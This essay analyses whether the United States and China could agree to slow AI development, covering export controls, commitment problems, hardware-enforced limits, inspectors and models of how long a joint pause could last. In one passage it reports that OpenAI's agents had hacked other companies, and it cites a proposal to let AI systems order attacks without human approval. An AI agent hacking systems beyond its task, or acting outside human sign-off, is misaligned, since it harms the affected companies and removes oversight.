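Parrack thinks the lead in compute makes the risk tolerable. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can make faster progress by running more AI researchers and experiments at once. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, split equally among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project.

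### Self-reliance and rare earths

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that tighter export controls push China to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, similarly concludes that the controls have gained time since 2022 but encouraged Chinese companies to get more from weaker hardware and to build a technology industry independent of the West. If that is right, each time the United States throttles China's access to compute, its next threat to do so becomes weaker.

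In 2026 Washington allowed China to buy the H200, but Chinese companies ordered few because they were trying to build their own chip industry. Beijing apparently wants self-reliance whether or not Washington offers to sell. If so, loosening the export controls would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers, and an offer of chips would tempt Beijing less than Americans suppose. Bessent thinks those chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which would leave some time for a threat to work.

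China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that China's export controls on these metals frightened Washington into a technology détente. The two countries reached a truce in late 2025, in which China promised to effectively lift its current and planned controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Among other things, the United States postponed for a year an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

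The truce restrained Washington more than its written terms required. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions that it might have used to punish Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce.

In the bargaining example, carrying out the threat to halve the follower's chances raises the leader's value from racing from 49 to 59.5. If losing rare earths would leave the leader worse off by more than 10.5, it will not carry out the threat, and the follower knows this.

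But Beijing's hold is incomplete. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington stopped Chinese developers from freely renting American chips in other countries. Xi still met Trump at the airport, and the trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new rule to test the détente, so China could still respond.

American companies make the threat less believable too. The chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, and Lawfare points out that they were lobbying to sell to the country Washington wanted their help restraining. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddle between selling and strict control, partly because the administration fears retaliation and partly because its technology advisers' influence rises and falls. That would make bargaining hard, because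 Beijing could not tell what it would lose by refusing a deal or avoid by accepting one.

If the American lead were very large, China might even be the one to demand a slowdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that superintelligence will come next and threatens war unless American development slows. To avoid a conflict that could become nuclear, the United States agrees and lets China verify the slowdown. China has too little compute to need much monitoring itself, and it might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of American growth.

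## Why should either side believe the other's promise?

In a slowdown, each country would give something up now in exchange for what the other promises to do years later, when one of them may be much stronger. No court could make either government keep its word. The two governments might therefore be unable to make a deal even if both wanted one.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists developed this idea to explain wars. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement should always leave both better off than a war would. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational governments may still fail to settle for two main reasons. They may conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Or they may understand each other perfectly but be unable to rely on the settlement, because one side is growing stronger and will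 later be able to demand better terms.

Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But the promise would have been worthless, because once Russia grew stronger, it could have pushed harder and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way without a war. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this account to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

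Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus, which is what the two sides together would gain by agreeing.

In the earlier bargaining example, racing was worth 49 to the leader and 21 to the follower, while an agreement gave them 90 to divide. Suppose the follower would use the slowdown to catch up, raising its chance of winning a later race from 30% to 60%. Racing would then be worth 42 to the follower, so it could reopen the deal and demand at least that much. The leader would be left with at most 48, less than the 49 it expects from racing now, so it would rather race now, even though both would prefer the original split of 59 and 31. The deal becomes impossible once the follower can raise its chance to about 59%.

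A follower worries that a leader who wins outright will keep everything. When the limits lock in the leader's position, the follower expects only 9 from the deal itself, compared with 21 from racing. If the leader promises a share of its winnings worth another 22, the follower will sign only if it thinks the leader is at least 55% likely to keep that promise. Promising 32, the most the leader can offer, lowers that figure to 38%, but also gives the leader more reason to break the promise.

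Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can often rely on the threat of retaliation to enforce promises. Fearon illustrates the limits of this threat with two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so repeated meetings don't make either of them safe. A race for superintelligence would be similar if the winner could permanently disable its rival. If winning brought only a few years of commercial advantage, the loser could still retaliate, so the threat would be more likely to work.

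Each government also has reasons to distrust the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, argues that the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure the treaty was ignored in China. Beijing could answer that Washington abandons agreements openly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice invoked its right to leave the Paris climate agreement, as Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

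### Exchanging concessions in small steps

Negotiators can try to divide a large shift in power into small ones. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. Each concession lets the state that receives it demand more, but the two never fight as long as small concessions change the odds of victory only slightly. They may fight if the next piece of land contains a feature, such as a mountain pass, that changes the odds abruptly.

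If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, Powell finds that the odds must jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. In the bargaining example, racing reduces what is at stake from 90 to 70, so *d* is about 0.22 and the required jump is about 29 percentage points, the same as the rise from 30% to 59% that made the deal impossible.

A leader could deliver chips in installments to give the follower a reason to keep its promise. Suppose the chips are worth 10 to the follower. If the leader delivers them all at once, the follower can take them and resume racing. If the leader delivers a tenth of them each quarter, after inspectors confirm that the follower has kept to the limits, a follower that cheats after the first delivery keeps chips worth 1 and loses the other 9. After the last delivery, the follower has nothing more to lose, so the leader would do better to keep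 supplying something, such as computing time, for as long as the limits last.

Small steps are less useful if a single one can shift power decisively, as taking a mountain pass can in the territorial model. In AI, a lead of a few weeks might decide the race once AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors. Each side also needs to benefit along the way. A state that is losing territory still benefits from the land it holds, but a leader that expects most of AI's value to come at the end gains little in the meantime to make up for a gradual decline.

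### Leaving data centres open to retaliation

Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy most of the other's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the deal has to be "trustless", meaning each side would gain from it even if it expected the other to cheat as much as possible. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States.

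In the Plan A scenario, stored chips partly address the leader's fear that the follower will use the slowdown to catch up. By 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, where its rival can't destroy them, in proportion to its share of compute before the deal, which was 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed what they could, the American advantage in compute would go from less than two to one back to ten to one. But China would keep the algorithms it had learned from published research.

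But the same figures give China a reason not to retaliate if the United States cheats. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. Forethought points out that under Plan A this fear would restrain the country meant to punish cheating, since China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests that the two countries could let AI systems order the attack without human approval, which would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

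Retaliation would also have to become faster over time. Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets total compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A cycle that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards limiting compute first and advancing slowly through software, although it accepts that progress through added compute is probably easier to make safe.

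An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that a breach would be hard to recognise. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's training run was dangerous. The plan has no agreed procedure for settling such a dispute short of threats and destruction, and this gap might deter governments from signing. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, and invited proposals for a better procedure.

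Governments can certainly damage data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, causing structural damage and cutting power. It is much less certain that a government would order such an attack in time, knowing it would lose its own data centres.

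### Owning one AI system together

If a leader can't credibly promise to share the gains from its AI system, it could share the system itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Similarly, two AI powers might own a system jointly and agree in advance how it should weigh their interests.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that giving fixed weights to the interests of an AI's owners, even equal weights, can be inefficient when the owners hold different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour,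 each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

More generally, an efficient jointly owned system gives more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs prove accurate. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob, in proportion to the probability each had assigned to red.

This could help the United States and China reach a deal, because their disagreement about who would win a race makes it more attractive. If Washington expects to stay ahead and Beijing expects to catch up, each can sign believing that the system will come to favour it. In other cases, such disagreement can leave no terms that both sides would accept.

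The rule would cause trouble when one of the owners turned out to be wrong. If Bob makes a second mistake at the same odds, his weight falls to about 1%. A government with so little weight would have little reason to keep contributing chips, and it might leave if it still had data centres of its own. So the efficient rule can produce the large, rapid shift in power that makes bargains fail. The owners could guarantee each other a minimum weight, such as a quarter, but the agreement would be less efficient. They would also need to know each other's real beliefs, as Critch and Russell assume they do, and a government might misstate its beliefs to get better odds.

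### Chips that enforce the limits

The two countries could also build the limits into their hardware. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a guarantee processor, which could prove what a chip had done and restrict what it would do in future.

Such chips could make an agreement more stable because they would reduce what the first side to defect would gain. In Fearon's analysis of surprise attacks, the greater the advantage of striking first, the more each side needs from peace to refrain from attacking. If the advantage is large enough, no division of what is at stake satisfies both.

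In the bargaining example, suppose that breaking the agreement first raises a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The leader then needs 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 to stay in the agreement and the follower needs 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35, a total of 98 when there is only 90 to divide. If the chips block forbidden training jobs, a cheater can use only the unrestricted hardware it has hidden. If that reduces the advantage to 5 points, the leader needs only 52.5 and the follower 24.5, which leaves 13 to share. With these numbers, an agreement can last if the advantage is no more than about 14 points.

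Neither country would trust a chip that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rivals could jointly examine an existing design or develop a new one. They could also fit every chip with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have the chip lock itself if the processors disagreed.

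Staff from each bloc would watch the factories, and testers would closely examine about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 100 compromised chips, the chance would be only about 10%. Sampling offers some protection against secret training runs, which need many chips, but a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model. Governments would also have to track large stocks of AI chips that lack the new processor.

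### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Until such chips are widespread, people will have to do more of the checking. Inspectors can't prevent a government from breaking an agreement, but if they discover a violation early, the other side can respond before the cheater gains much. Foreign inspectors would also partly answer the National Institute for Public Policy's objection, because the agreement would not depend on China enforcing the rules against itself.

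A promise about large data centres would be easier to believe than one about drones, because compliance would be easier to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify international AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. Harack adds that governments could start now on research that would make later inspections cheaper and less of a security risk.

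The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could learn more than visiting inspectors, because they could read training plans, talk to researchers and notice a project missing from the official reports. Such evaluators would suit an agreement between American companies, because an independent evaluator could report a breach without revealing one company's methods to another. The evaluator's contract would have to guarantee continued access and the right to report, or the company could end the arrangement when it wanted to cheat.

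If the United States and China evaluated each other's AI developers, an evaluator with an employee's access would be well placed to spy. Both governments would probably accept foreign inspectors at a chip factory long before they let them join a research team.

### Agreeing how to leave

A government may find a promise to hold back for a few years easier to believe than a permanent one. Finke considers a limit on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, and recommends that it last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

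Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, the members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead of it. They would also have warning if one of their own wanted to resume racing. But the warning would help only members that could restart quickly, and a company that had lost its researchers during the pause might not manage that in four months.

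Members of a treaty can disagree about whether a country has left it. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

A fixed end date revives the commitment problem. Finke warns that companies confident that the limit will lapse could prepare beforehand for a sprint. A follower that had caught up by the fifth year could also reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. If the limit instead continued until the members agreed to lift it, the follower would lose that power but might refuse to join. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would at least avoid releasing everyone on the same day.

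### Deals near the end of a simulated race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies in a race to build advanced AI. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the two governments usually failed to agree on terms. When they did rush into an agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or military conflict followed.

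In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, much as Fearon's declining state would. Almost every time a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator offered it the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did.

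These findings are only suggestive. They rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in written reports for 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders may be wrong. Asking teams in secret whether they want to cheat may also encourage them to do it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires a guarantee, made before anyone wins, that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy. To stop the winner from going back on it, they tentatively suggest building safeguards into the AI systems themselves and letting the other side check that the safeguards are there. This would need unprecedented cooperation on some of the most sensitive technology either country has. In the games, a good outcome was most likely when players recognised the danger early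 and had years to build trust and agree on strict verification.

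## When should a leader make its offer?

Trust takes years to build, and a leader whose lead shrinks in that time will have less to bargain with. In the opening example, the leader won 70% of races, and splitting the gain from an agreement evenly gave it 59 and the follower 31. If the follower catches up and each side wins half of all races, racing is worth 35 to each, and an even split of the gain gives them 45 each. The agreement still adds 20 to their combined payoff, but the leader gets 14 less than it would have before.

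### Why a follower may wait

A follower that expects to catch up within a year can sign now for a payoff of 31 or sign later for 45. Waiting is risky because the race continues in the meantime. If that year carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, still well above 31. The follower would prefer to sign now on today's terms only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 31%.

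The leader can improve its offer. If both sides expect it to lose its lead, waiting is worth 40.5 to each, so both gain by signing now and taking 45 each. The leader then gets an equal's terms while it is still ahead, because the decline both sides foresee has already weakened its bargaining position.

If the leader instead expects to stay ahead, it values waiting at 0.9 × 59 = 53.1. The two sides together then want 93.6, but there is only 90 to divide, so they race for another year, each expecting better terms afterward. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a related standoff between AI companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, they fight a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give up first.

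### Why the strongest leaders offer the least

The example so far keeps the danger of racing fixed at 30%. In practice, a leader with a long lead has time for more precautions, while two rivals that are nearly level may drop them. If racing becomes more dangerous as the lead shrinks, the leader has the least to gain from an agreement when its lead is longest, which is also when it could get the best terms.

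| Leader's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe from racing | Racing is worth to the leader | Leader's share of an agreement | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 76.5 | 79 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 49 | 59 | 10 |
| 50% | 40% | 30 | 45 | 15 |

A leader in the top row could claim 79 of the 90, but the agreement would improve its position by only 2.5. The cost of inspections, or a quarrel with its own companies, could easily outweigh that.

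American policy in 2026 fits this pattern. When Trump and Xi agreed on the channel for AI incidents in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even Anthropic, which favours pacing, wrote that America and its allies compete from "a position of great strength" and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September, saying a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause", Center for American Progress reports. If China signed an agreement to pause, that would meet Bessent's objection but not Trump's concern about preserving US leadership.

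### The case for an early offer

A leader that makes its offer early has more to trade. Chips and access to models are worth most to a follower that cannot yet make its own, and the leader's methods gradually spread to rivals even without an agreement.

Promises to share the prize are also cheapest before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two evenly matched countries each promise to give the other 20 if they win. Each is as likely to collect the money as to pay it, so the exchange costs neither anything on average. Once one country has a 70% chance of winning, the same exchange costs it an average of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8.

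The United States and China are no longer evenly matched, but a leader that might fall behind can still benefit from a rule that binds whoever is ahead. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that when a country builds a model that exceeds the state of the art by an agreed threshold, it should give others time to strengthen their defences. The rule would restrain the United States first, and would bind China in the same way if a Chinese model took the lead.

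Delay could also leave the two sides negotiating at the worst time, when the rival has nearly caught up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two nearly level states typically race, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. An offer may also come too late. Plan A's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Lifland and colleagues warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

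Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need China's cooperation. China would still have a reason to sign, because the pause would be conditional. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

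### The case for waiting

A government that doubts the danger will not give up much to avoid it, and better evidence may come with time. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The following year the two countries agreed on a hotline and a limited ban on nuclear tests. But McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, thinks that waiting for a similar scare over AI would risk disaster. A leader can also make more use of the evidence it already has. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies, and let the Chinese delegation ask questions.

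McGuire would use the time to widen the lead. He argues that China will not accept real limits while it believes it can close an eight-month gap, and that much tighter export controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI. A wider lead might end the follower's hope of catching up, but it would also move the leader into the top row of the table, where it has little reason to offer anything.

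Another problem, according to a commentary in China Books Review, is that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it believes it is. The commentary also argues that, if nuclear history is any guide, the United States and China are unlikely to have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. (The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan, the American offer in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and tested its own bomb three years later.) If the commentary is right, an early offer would set out terms that China might accept only later.

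Verification gives a leader a more practical reason to wait. Lifland and colleagues think that if the United States and China made a deal without preparing for it, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. If equipment such as devices that restrict chips to running existing models were already in place, far more chips could keep working.

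Companies can find it easier to agree on a windfall clause if they wait until they know who is ahead. In the example by Bova and colleagues with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, the companies sign before they know their positions if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. By the same formulas, about 41 cents is enough on average once they know. With five companies and an enmity of 1, waiting makes agreement harder. The companies sign early if they value a donated dollar at only 7 cents, but need about 22 cents later, because a known leader has more to lose than a company with a one-in-five chance of leading. Bova and colleagues advise against waiting in any case, because persuading every competitor takes time and safety research needs to start soon.

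A leader can act in stages. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification, which would keep a later deal possible. The two governments have made a modest start. Before the Shenzhen summit, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that their dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models.

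### What changes when rivals know where they stand

To bargain with its lead, a leader has to convince the follower that the lead exists. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether such knowledge makes a race safer. They start from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety and the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

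e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score 0.2 higher than the rival's gives a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains by skipping precautions, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

As in the original model, knowing each other's capabilities makes states more careful if those capabilities are far apart and less careful if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than secrecy while decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion, because extra effort then turns more reliably into progress. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew whether a bomb would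 take a pound of uranium or many tons. As the answer became clearer, the work became secret and the Americans took more risks to finish it.

A leader has reason to make its offer early, because it can safely show its strength while its lead is wide and the outcome is still uncertain. The same demonstration near the end of a close race could make rivals speed up. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it proved that it was narrowly ahead in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

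Claims without proof can backfire too. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. American officials could not check the claim, and the United States built missiles faster instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

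Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases only to illustrate their model, so the cases support it less strongly than a test would. The model also leaves out agreements. Two rivals that learned they were evenly matched might cut corners, as the model predicts, or they might negotiate because neither could count on winning.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

An early agreement still has to last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out how long two countries could keep up a joint pause before cheating became too tempting.

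Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at *F* and the follower at *B*, the follower's progress each month is

*a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*B* + δ × (*F* − *B*).

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at *a* and doubles every 12 months (*t* is the time in months), because compute doubles every six months and research speeds up with the square root of compute. It also becomes ten times faster as *B* rises from 0 to 1, because better AI helps with the research. The rest is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, about 10.6%, and stops when the follower catches up.

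Diffusion explains why a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that stops. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the gap is 6 units and the follower has been keeping pace at 1 unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less left to copy and slows down. After six months it is still 1.9 units behind, and it needs about six more to close the gap, mostly through its own research. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops and δ is the monthly diffusion per unit of gap. Here *u* is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, which gives 12.1 months.

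Gan inferred how much Chinese progress comes from diffusion rather than measuring it. The inputs came from Lifland and colleagues, who put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make those figures consistent. In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the simplified model, the share ranges from 58% for an eight-month lead to 94% for a four-month lead.

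### How the time to answer cheating runs out

During a joint pause, neither country improves its AI, so the gap stays the same. But both keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more to use. A follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that cheats after a year of compliance needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader must detect the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

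Each government in Gan's model gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race openly, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. A cheater that is caught in time ends up in an open race and gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because a cheater can then expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. As the time to respond gets shorter, keeping the chance that high takes more inspection work, which raises the cost of monitoring. No country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

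| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Left from the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

An agreement can therefore hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. If *C* is the payoff from cooperation, *R* from an open race and *T* from successful cheating, and if *w* is the time to respond and η the price of monitoring, the condition for each country is

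ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η.

When the two countries differ, monitoring must be strong enough to deter the one more tempted to break the agreement, and the most they will pay for it depends on the one that gains less. With Gan's numbers (η is 27), *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
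|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. Gan assumes this research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cheaper monitoring helps more. The calculation stops at 31.8 months because after that point the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Halving the cost of inspections adds about 13 months to the agreement, which is a strong reason to work on verification before a pause begins.

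The standard of deterrence here is low. A 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to make it unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for even on the first day.

### Equally matched rivals

An agreement between near equals is harder to keep. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement needs 6.9 months, so the pause cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would need only 3.45 months.

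If the two countries are level in capability as well, one that cheats is ahead from the first day of cheating, so an agreement can hold only if a slight lead is not enough to win. Cooperation can last 12.4 months if winning takes a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if six months' worth is enough. A leader that waits until its rival has caught up may therefore get a worse share of an agreement that also ends sooner.

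A strong leader has a different problem, which is that the follower gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. In Gan's main example, each country would get half of the control over AI after an open race, even though one is six months ahead. If the leader would get 60% instead, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. At 70%, the leader's chance of winning in the opening example, the same formula requires a response time of about 16 months, but only 12 are available. The leader would at least have to compensate the follower to get an agreement started.

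### Which numbers are assumptions

The dates come from a scenario, and nobody has measured most of its inputs. Besides the lag and the catch-up time, Gan took three figures from Lifland and colleagues: a full-speed sprint across the whole capability scale takes 18 months, it carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a government limit on each company's risk would lower that chance to about 40%. They offered all three "for the sake of example". Gan chose the rate of compute growth, the cost of monitoring, and the values that governments place on survival and on control of AI, and says no evidence guides those values.

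The 75% figure shapes Gan's simulation of the race. If both countries sprint, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80%. A joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These reductions assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

The limit of 18.9 months assumes milder risks of 10% if both countries comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Under the simulated risks, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It cannot start earlier because racing is so dangerous that a leader that caught the follower cheating would tolerate the cheating rather than restart its own development, and the follower knows this. Six months of safety research make the threat to restart believable. If Gan lowers the 75% to 25%, racing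 is less dangerous, so cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

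The prediction that response time will shrink rests on far fewer assumptions than the dates do. It holds whenever chips accumulate during a pause and a secret programme could use them. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would be quick enough on the first day of Gan's pause, but a year later the follower could catch up before inspectors found the programme. Negotiators could limit the stock of chips or require inspectors to work faster each year.

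## What happened when earlier leaders offered to give up a lead?

Three times, the United States offered to give up or share a military lead if its rivals accepted limits too. The offers concerned battleships in 1921, atomic bombs in 1946 and missile defence in 1986. Britain and Japan accepted the first offer, but the Soviet Union did not accept either of the others.

### Battleships: the Washington conference of 1921–22

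After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships, the largest battleships and battle cruisers. Britain had the strongest existing fleet, but the United States had the greatest capacity to build. The historian Tadashi Nakatani, in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), cites a Japanese estimate that put the existing British, American and Japanese fleets in the ratio 147 to 100 to 70.5. The United States had 15 more capital ships under construction and the world's strongest economy. If the race went on, Britain could expect to end up third.

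The American lead would therefore grow as long as Congress kept paying for it, which was uncertain. According to the historian John Maurer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a resolution asking President Warren Harding to negotiate naval cuts, although Harding wanted to finish the ships. Harding told a friendly journalist that he would first talk "sweetly and patiently" to the other powers, and would race them if they refused. A refusal would also have helped him get the money from Congress, which made the threat more believable.

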